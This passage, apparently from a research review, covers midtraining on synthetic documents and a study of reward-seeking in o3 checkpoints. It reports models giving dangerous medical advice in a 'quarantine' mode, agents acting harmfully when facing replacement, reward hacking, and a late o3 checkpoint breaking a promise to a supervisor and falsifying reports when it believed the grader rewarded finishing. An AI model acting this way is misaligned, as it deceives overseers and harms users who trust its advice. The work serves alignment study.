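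OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, so the later training contained no examples of good behavior for the stories to explain. This may be why the effect faded, since Li and colleagues found that documents had far less effect without matching fine-tuning.

### Confining bad behavior to a marked mode

Documents might also limit what a model learns from bad examples. Geodesic, which published the toy model of two motives, tested this in September 2026. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new word to a model's vocabulary as the name of a "quarantine" mode. They then trained the model on documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode and normally outside it. In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher explains in a note that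 outside the mode the AI would have told the user to get emergency help.

The team used a pretrained Nemotron model with 120 billion weights. After teaching it to chat, they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with an instruction in each conversation that the model was in quarantine mode. Training on such data normally makes a model broadly harmful. But here the data fit both "this assistant is malicious" and "this assistant gives bad advice in quarantine mode", and the documents supported the second explanation.

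Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't read the documents. Across six broader tests, it behaved badly 17% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the other model. Some of the advice in the training data was in German or Shakespearean English, and the model still picked up those styles outside the mode. So the documents reduced the spread of the harm without blocking everything else the model learned from the data.

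However, the model also gave risky advice without the new word. When O'Brien and colleagues told it in ordinary words that it was "in quarantine mode", its rate of risky advice rose to 51%. Calling the mode "sandbox" or "simulation" raised the rate to 38% and 43%, respectively. The same prompts had produced no risky advice before the harmful fine-tuning. The model had attached the behavior to a broader concept than the one the researchers defined, even though they had invented the word to avoid other associations.

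The content of the documents explains only part of the benefit. Documents about an AI that, in quarantine mode, relates everything to baking also reduced bad behavior after this fine-tuning, though generally by less. In a version that used reinforcement learning to reward risky advice, the baking documents failed, but documents covering several kinds of misbehavior kept the harm confined in every run.

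The best amount of documents was about 300 million tokens. With 1.8 billion, the rate of risky advice was 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn the bad behavior in such documents more easily than the condition attached to it. The settings that worked on a model with 120 billion weights failed on one with 30 billion and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion.

A much simpler method, *inoculation prompting*, did at least as well as the quarantine documents in the main experiment. Developers skip the documents, instruct the model to give dangerous advice during the harmful fine-tuning, and remove the instruction afterward. The resulting model gave risky advice less often than the one trained on quarantine documents, and showed about the same amount of broader harm. The method relies on what the model already understands by "dangerous advice", so developers don't have to build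 a new concept.

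## The ship-dispatch experiment

In the cheese-preference experiment, every fine-tuning example fit the value the documents described. In real fine-tuning data, a few examples may favor a rival value by accident. Baines and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Arcadia Impact, tested whether a motive learned from documents persists when the fine-tuning data include such examples.

### Two ways to choose a crew

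The experiment is set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can have either of two motives. One is profit, and because each voyage pays a fixed sum, the most profitable crew is always the cheapest. The other is to follow a charter that ignores cost. Under the charter, the clerk rules out any crew that lacks the skill or specialty the voyage needs, or that has already made three voyages that week. It then picks the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, breaking ties by the longest wait since the last voyage, then by the most deferrals that quarter, then by registry rank.

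In one training example, the voyage has a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest has a skill level of 5 and costs 405 coins in total. The other four crews have skill levels of 2 or 3 and cost at least 510 coins, so a dispatcher would choose Kest whether it was motivated by profit or by the charter. If Kest charged 360 coins more, a dispatcher motivated by profit would choose the 510-coin crew, but one motivated by the charter would still choose Kest. Kest would then cost 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew, which is about the average difference in the researchers' tests.

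The training had three stages:

1. **Midtraining.** One copy of the model read synthetic memos, blog posts and reports about clerks who follow the charter. Another read about clerks who maximize profit. Both also read an equal amount of ordinary text, and a control copy read only ordinary text.
2. **Instruction training.** All the copies learned to follow instructions from the same 100 million tokens of general examples.
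3. **Fine-tuning.** The copies imitated 8,192 crew assignments, which named a crew without giving a reason.

The researchers used two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion weights, and GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion. They varied the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion weights.

### What the ambiguous examples taught

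The table shows how often GLM chose the charter's crew and how often it chose the cheapest crew when the two differed. In the remaining cases it named another crew or gave an unreadable answer. The charter and profit copies were each trained on 190 million tokens of documents, counting all four passes through the same text.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Ordinary text only | Profit documents |
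|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% charter, 14% cheapest | 16% charter, 7% cheapest | 19% charter, 30% cheapest |
| All ambiguous | **90% charter**, 7% cheapest | 37% charter, 55% cheapest | 5% charter, **92% cheapest** |
| 2% favor profit | 13% charter, 82% cheapest | 5% charter, 92% cheapest | 0% charter, 62% cheapest |
| 2% favor the charter | 92% charter, 5% cheapest | 77% charter, 9% cheapest | 38% charter, 46% cheapest |

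When both motives fit every example, the documents largely determined which one the model learned. The first two rows also provide the control needed for the prior-learning test. Before fine-tuning, the charter copy and the control copy both favored the charter's crew by a little over two to one. Fine-tuning on the same ambiguous examples raised the charter copy's preference to about 13 to 1 but shifted the control copy toward profit. The charter documents therefore seem to have changed what the model learned from the examples, although the comparison is rough because more than half of the control copy's early answers were unreadable.

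The documents had a similar effect on the Gemma models. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter copy of the 27-billion-weight Gemma chose the charter's crew 75% of the time, compared with 43% for its control. For the 12-billion-weight Gemma, the rates were 65% and 22%.

### The effect of 164 conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk acted on the opposite motive. The charter copy's rate of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit copy's rate of profit choices fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues say this reverses the preference in either direction, but the profit copy still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew.

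The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so the 164 examples total about 49,000 to 197,000 tokens, which rules out the lowest figure. The model read the examples twice, so 80,000 tokens is plausible for one pass and 180,000 for both. The 190 million tokens of documents also include repeated passes, so the fairer comparison is with 180,000, a ratio of about a thousand to one. Only the clerk's answers, about 2% of each example, counted toward the loss.

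This result is less surprising than the ratio makes it seem, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives, and every example that distinguished them favored the new one. Suppose an idealized learner initially thinks the charter explanation is 1,000 times more likely than the profit one, and expects a charter-following clerk to pick the cheapest crew by mistake one time in ten. Each conflicting example then makes profit about ten times more likely relative to the charter, so four examples would put profit ahead. Profit also wins in the toy model once it earns more reward than the competing motive.

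The same sensitivity could help a designer who notices the ambiguity. With 164 examples that favored the charter, the control copy's rate of charter choices rose from 37% to 77%, even without documents about the charter. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels similarly helped agents learn to pursue the coin.

Another experiment in the paper is more worrying for midtraining. The researchers made 10% of the examples favor the charter and 10% favor profit, and left the rest ambiguous. The documents lost most of their effect, although they might have been expected to decide between the two motives, since neither fit the data better. Perhaps the model stopped relying consistently on either motive because neither could explain all the examples.

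More midtraining helped only a little. After a billion tokens of charter documents, GLM chose the charter's crew only 17% of the time when 2% of the examples favored profit.

### Endorsing the charter and choosing the cheapest crew

The charter copy trained on conflicting examples still answered questions much like the copy trained only on ambiguous ones. Baines and colleagues quizzed both copies on the charter's rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and asked about unrelated situations, such as whether to order from a cheaper supplier or one favored by a fairness policy. The two copies scored about equally well on the quiz and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who only questioned them would miss a large difference in how they act.

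The conflicting examples therefore left the model's concept of the charter in place but greatly reduced how much its choices depended on that concept. The model still followed the charter more often when doing so cost little extra, which shows that some dependence remained. The copy trained only on ambiguous examples followed the charter at about the same rate regardless of cost.

Telling the larger Gemma model to act as a dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, made no significant difference to the charter's influence. Listing all the rules in the prompt did help restore it.

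### Rules the model never saw in action

A designer can't demonstrate every behavior that matters, so documents would be especially useful if they could teach the rest. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that all followed the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The other two rules, the weekly limit and the deferral tie-break, appeared only in the documents.

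All the models learned the five demonstrated rules, even those that had never read about the charter. When one of the other two rules decided the choice, reading the documents raised GLM's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% and the larger Gemma's from 26% to 37%, both still too low to rely on.

About half of the documents worked through a decision about particular crews, and part of this benefit came from those examples. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the documents helped less. In a separate test on the 12-billion-weight Gemma, they removed the worked examples for every rule and fine-tuned on ambiguous assignments. The model then chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, down from 65% with the examples. The control chose it 22% of the time.

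The general descriptions contained at least one example. In one memo, a crew with three deferrals must come before a crew with one, which is close to a demonstration. Documents with no examples might have worked even less well.

The researchers found a similar problem with an invented programming language, "Python 4". Every line of Python 4 ends with two semicolons, and the language has a third truth value, Perhaps, besides True and False. Models read documents about eight of its rules, then trained on programs that used only four of them. After training on 1,024 examples, about a tenth of which were ordinary chat, GLM's use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, use of those other four fell from 48% to 9%.

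The training programs never used the other four rules, so imitating those programs may have taught the models to write code without the rules. The models still got better at solving problems that seemed to call for the rules, mostly through workarounds. For example, they multiplied matrices the long way instead of using Python 4's built-in symbol. Someone who checked only whether the programs worked could have concluded that the models had adopted the rules.

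### Reinforcement learning on the same choices

The researchers also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. This required a model that could already reason, so they took the weight changes from midtraining a base version of Gemma 4 and added them to Google's finished assistant. They then rewarded correct answers to the ambiguous assignments.

When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its rate of charter choices by only 8 percentage points. With imitation, the gain was 34 points in the paper's text and 20 in its results table. After reinforcement learning, both the charter copy and the control chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

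The model's preference before fine-tuning may explain some of this. At that point, this charter copy chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the charter's crew 26% of the time, whereas GLM's charter copy had favored the charter's crew by more than two to one. In the toy model, training on a tie strengthens whichever motive starts out stronger, and in this charter copy that was profit.

The result was milder when the model was allowed to reason. The charter copy followed the charter moderately more often than the control before reinforcement learning, and the difference shrank slightly afterward. In its written reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

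### An invented rulebook against a familiar motive

Baines and colleagues used a fictional world so that associations from pretraining would not confuse the results. The experiment is therefore a good test of what documents can do by themselves, but a weaker test of whether training can attach behavior to a concept the model has already learned well. Any language model is trained on a great deal of text about profit, but the charter was a new list of rules about deferrals and registry ranks. A designer who wants a model to be honest can build on a much richer concept than the charter.

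One comparison suggests that familiarity helps. In GLM, the profit motive survived conflicting examples better than the charter did. With 2% of the examples favoring the charter, the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. With 2% favoring profit, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the control. But the Gemma models showed no comparable resistance, whichever goal the conflicting examples favored.

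The researchers also added conflicting examples to Li and colleagues' test of agents that discover they will be replaced. This test involves concepts that models have already learned well, such as harm and self-preservation. Without conflicting examples, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 6% of the time with the documents and 44% without them. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples violated the spec, the rates rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate of harm only when 80% of the examples violated the spec. The documents therefore gave partial protection. However, the remaining examples in this test demonstrated the intended behavior, whereas those in the dispatch experiment were ambiguous.

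Li and colleagues had reported greater resistance to conflicting examples. However, in that experiment, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions was already about 50% with no conflicting examples, which left little room for it to rise. They reported a rate of 5% for the same condition elsewhere.

An approximate repeat of the cheese-preference experiment on six models also gave mixed results. For each value, the researchers measured how strongly a model expressed it, $T$, with and without the documents ($D$) and the cheese examples ($C$). They then calculated

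$$\big[T(D,C)-T(\text{no }D,C)\big]-\big[T(D,\text{no }C)-T(\text{no }D,\text{no }C)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents when the model also trains on the cheese examples, and the second is their effect without those examples. The difference between the two is zero if the effects of the two kinds of training simply add up. It was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama, the model family from the original experiment, it was positive for America but not for affordability. The documents can therefore change what the model learns from the cheese examples, but not reliably.

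The general post-training in the dispatch experiment was also minimal. It used about a tenth as many tokens as the public recipe it was based on, and left out reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most conditions had only one training run. The researchers expect that AI companies have better unpublished methods.

### Whether the effects of midtraining last

Studies from 2026 disagree about how well the effects of midtraining survive later training. The benefits of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the model's behavior kept improving during it. But the effects of OpenAI's stories about AI mostly faded.

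On all of OpenAI's chat tests, the copies trained on stories about good or bad AIs did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The subject of the stories may therefore have mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Chat behavior also generally improved as reinforcement learning continued, which affected the scores more than the choice of stories did.

The two companies used different kinds of later training, which could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded behavior like that in the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) supports the idea that the content of later training matters. In that study, midtraining made an 8-billion-parameter model more compassionate toward animals. Training it to be helpful then weakened this compassion significantly, but training it to code did not. *Helpfulness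 Hurts* attributes this to the helpfulness training competing for the same internal representations.

Training on unrelated material can sometimes do harm, though. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* describes further training of two of the Qwen3-32B models that Li's team had released. The new data didn't involve harmful actions by agents, but both models drifted back toward their original rate of such actions. The model that had been trained on the documents drifted less. Both models also regained ability on a difficult science test, so the earlier drop in harmful actions may have come partly from their being less capable. This was a single training run.

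The documents differed too. Anthropic's included detailed descriptions of Claude, the model being trained, whereas OpenAI's showed fictional AIs, such as a data-center monitor named Astra, making isolated choices. A model may have less reason to apply a story about Astra to itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

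## Whether reinforcement learning turned OpenAI's o3 toward its grader

Profit and the charter are reasons for choosing a ship's crew, and neither would help a model write a poem or fix a program. But the rival concept "what the grader wants" fits nearly every task in reinforcement learning. (The *grader* is whatever process scores the model's outputs.) A language model has presumably learned this concept in pretraining, before it receives any reward.

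Extra training examples can weaken most rival concepts. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, for instance, meant that running right no longer always earned the reward. But the concept "what the grader rewards" still fits after a developer changes which answers earn reward. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will therefore score well on any example the developer adds. Where the grader makes mistakes, such a model can even outscore one that has the intended goal.

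Turner argued that a model trained on reward need not end up wanting it, which leaves open whether some models do. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied this question in o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition includes a model that pleases the grader only to avoid being modified, but excludes one that earns high reward without ever representing the grader.

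### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Reward-seeking is sometimes obvious. When a user asked one version of o3 for an odd number, the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is an unreliable test, because capable models may recognize that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should do what the user asked because graders would reward that, so a reward-seeking model can behave like one that aims to help the user.

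Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models about the grader through synthetic documents rather than in the prompt. They first taught one belief at a time, such as that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to ordinary loops. If the model then writes comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This problem arose in early trials, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

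The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy reads the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops})-R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

If the two copies use comprehensions in 90% and 20% of programs, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties and negative if it sides with users.

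Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents described only what each party prefers, because a model that read about other AIs obeying the grader might imitate them. The researchers also tested two other choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is correct. The other parties were OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They included the law because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code.

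This is a form of the alteration test. It changes what the model believes the grader wants, without directly editing the model's internal activity, and checks whether its behavior changes accordingly.

### Checks on models with known motives

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap in favor of the grader over users.

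On three other kinds of coding task, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and this version had learned its new motive least well. Its gaps had still moved toward users compared with the original model's. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that comparing two versions of a model gives safer evidence than a single gap does.

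Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had separately trained two models to *reward-hack*, meaning to cheat on tasks for a higher score. For comprehensions, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that this difference matches Redwood's own view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat. Choosing comprehensions isn't cheating, so the training seems to have strengthened something broader than particular ways of cheating.

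### Four checkpoints of one training run

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. All four came from an o3 reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies to cover every combination of party pair, style choice and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

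On average across those tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader.

Højmark and colleagues separately examined several explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The small gaps between the other parties don't by themselves rule out better learning, because a model that doesn't care whether users or the leadership get their way would show no gap however well it learned what each wanted. Better learning could also have magnified an existing preference for the grader.

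The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises and on coding tasks that pose an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often on the last two kinds of task.

The most striking result comes from the task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped the two roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

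| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentages have little room to move near 0% or 100%, so for coding style the researchers mainly compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

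Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty made almost no difference when the grader favored finishing the task. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treats any deception as a failure, reasoned that its score would depend on the tests passing, made the promise and then broke it. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, but the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

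After learning that graders reward honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time. A developer who tested it then would have seen a good score that might have disappeared if the model's belief about the grader changed. Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed how much it had changed during training either, because the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader about equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts, on separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

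### How far the o3 result reaches

The experiment is good evidence that the model's behavior came to depend more on a concept it already had, but it can't show why the model acts on that concept. A model that values approval for its own sake would produce the same gap as one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

The gap also depends on both how much a model favors the grader and how often it infers that a grader is present. A late checkpoint, trained on many more automatically scored coding tasks, might infer that any coding task is scored. That would widen the gap even if the model favored graders no more than before. The distinction matters for ordinary conversation, where a model may not infer that anyone is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and say that a model may seek reward in some contexts but not in others.

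The documents could also have introduced a bias. The researchers matched the amount of text about each party and tried to make the descriptions equally favorable, but some other difference may have made one party more persuasive. Such a difference could more easily explain the size of a gap than its growth, since every checkpoint was given the same kind of documents.

A single run also can't show which part of the training caused the rise, or whether safety training would have reversed it. Safety training might teach a model to value honesty, or it might teach the model only that graders reward honesty in certain situations. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second, because the model would look safer while pursuing the same goals.

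*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The result in o3 may therefore depend on something about its training, such as how long it lasted or which tasks it used, and more training of this kind doesn't automatically make a model side with its grader.

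Reinforcement learning seems to make Olmo more aware of being tested. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-weight version wrote that it might be in a test. But a model can recognize a test without pursuing a high score more strongly.

Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. Anthropic altered the model's activity to counteract its internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training, so some of its success depended on that representation. The result passes the alteration test without relying on synthetic documents.

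### Why training might favor the grader concept

The *behavioral selection model*, a theory from December 2025, predicts an AI's motives from how likely each pattern of thought was to begin with and how much it leads to behavior that training reinforces. It treats motives as a way to predict what an AI will do, without assuming that the network contains a separate part for each one.

In the earlier toy model, a motive's success rate was fixed. *Physics of RL* lets success rates improve with practice. It compares reasoning about the grader with a *local skill*, a method that suits one kind of task, and uses three quantities:

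- The **skill gap** is how much more often the model succeeds when it reasons about the grader than when it relies on the local skill.
- **Learnability** is how quickly each approach improves with practice.
- **Transfer** is how much training in one environment, meaning one kind of task, carries over to another.

Suppose a model reasons about the grader with probability $p$. It succeeds with probability $a$ when it does and $b$ when it doesn't. The policy gradient changes the log-odds of reasoning about the grader at a rate proportional to

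$$p(1-p)(a-b)$$

With $p=0.1$, $a=0.6$ and $b=0.4$, this is 0.018. The habit keeps growing as long as it has the higher success rate. But the model practices its local skill nine times as often. If $b$ reaches 0.6 before $a$ improves, the growth stops. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can therefore become dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves fast enough to gain one.

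Adding a second environment can give a model more practice at reasoning about the grader, relative to the skills specific to each environment. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at coding tasks and reasons about the grader in 100 of them, leaving 900 that practice ordinary coding. If the developer instead splits the 1,000 attempts between coding and customer service emails, ordinary coding and ordinary email writing get 450 each. The grader skill still gets 100, provided that working out what the grader checks is the same skill in both environments. Each local skill then gets 4.5 times as much practice as the grader skill, compared with 9 times when the model trained only on coding.

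The habit of predicting how the grader scores work can also spread to other tasks. If predicting the hidden tests earns reward in coding, the model may start predicting how the grader scores emails, a task where learning more Python won't help.

With nine environments, each local skill would get 100 attempts, the same as the grader skill. If the model reasoned about the grader in only 1% of its attempts, it would take 99 environments to make the numbers equal. The simulations in *Physics of RL* similarly show that the rarer such reasoning is at first, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. These simulations assume that reasoning about the grader starts with a higher success rate than local skills and transfers at least as well.

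The two-environment example keeps the total number of attempts fixed, so adding emails halves the coding practice. With twice the computing power, the model could make its full 900 ordinary coding attempts, which might be enough to master coding and remove the grader skill's advantage.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood proposed a more formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the method Trait Selection Decomposition and tests it on several training setups. Arguments about which traits training favors have mostly been qualitative, and measurements like these could help test them.

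If *Physics of RL* is right, the usual advice to train on varied data could backfire here, because variety may strengthen the goal of doing "what the grader wants". In CoinRun, variety weakened the unintended goal. But "do what the user intends" also applies to nearly every task, so generality alone doesn't favor the grader over the user. Which goal training strengthens more would depend on how often the model initially acts on each, how well each transfers, and how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want.

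### Objections to the toy models

*Physics of RL* classifies each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and lists this among its unrealistic assumptions. A model might write code to help the user and also check what the tests require in the same attempt. If most attempts mix the two motives, the calculation can't determine which one causes the behavior. Højmark and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating reward-seeking as a matter of degree.

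The post also assumes that practice at a local skill never improves attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. This seems unlikely, because a model that has guessed the hidden tests still has to write code that passes them. The author expects that allowing for this would make reward-seeking win more easily. A commenter pointed out an opposing effect. If reasoning about the grader adds only a little to a local skill the model needs anyway, improving that skill further may work better.

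Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should strengthen general abilities that developers want, along with any general motive. The post also doesn't predict that every reward-seeker will behave badly. In an unfamiliar situation with no grader, a model might do what a good grader would reward if there were one, and so behave well. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring skill gaps and transfer in specially trained models, because large commercial runs involve too many factors at once to check each assumption.

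Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that researchers still can't predict well how an intervention will change a model's motives, as opposed to its actions. One reason may be that several motives can earn the maximum reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of these motives and has no special advantage over the others.

Redwood also thinks that inoculation prompting can let a model with the intended motives score nearly as well in training as one that wants reward. If the training instructions permit a shortcut, a model that wants to follow instructions can take it too. In the earlier toy model, when two motives are tied, training favors the one the model acts on more often at the start.
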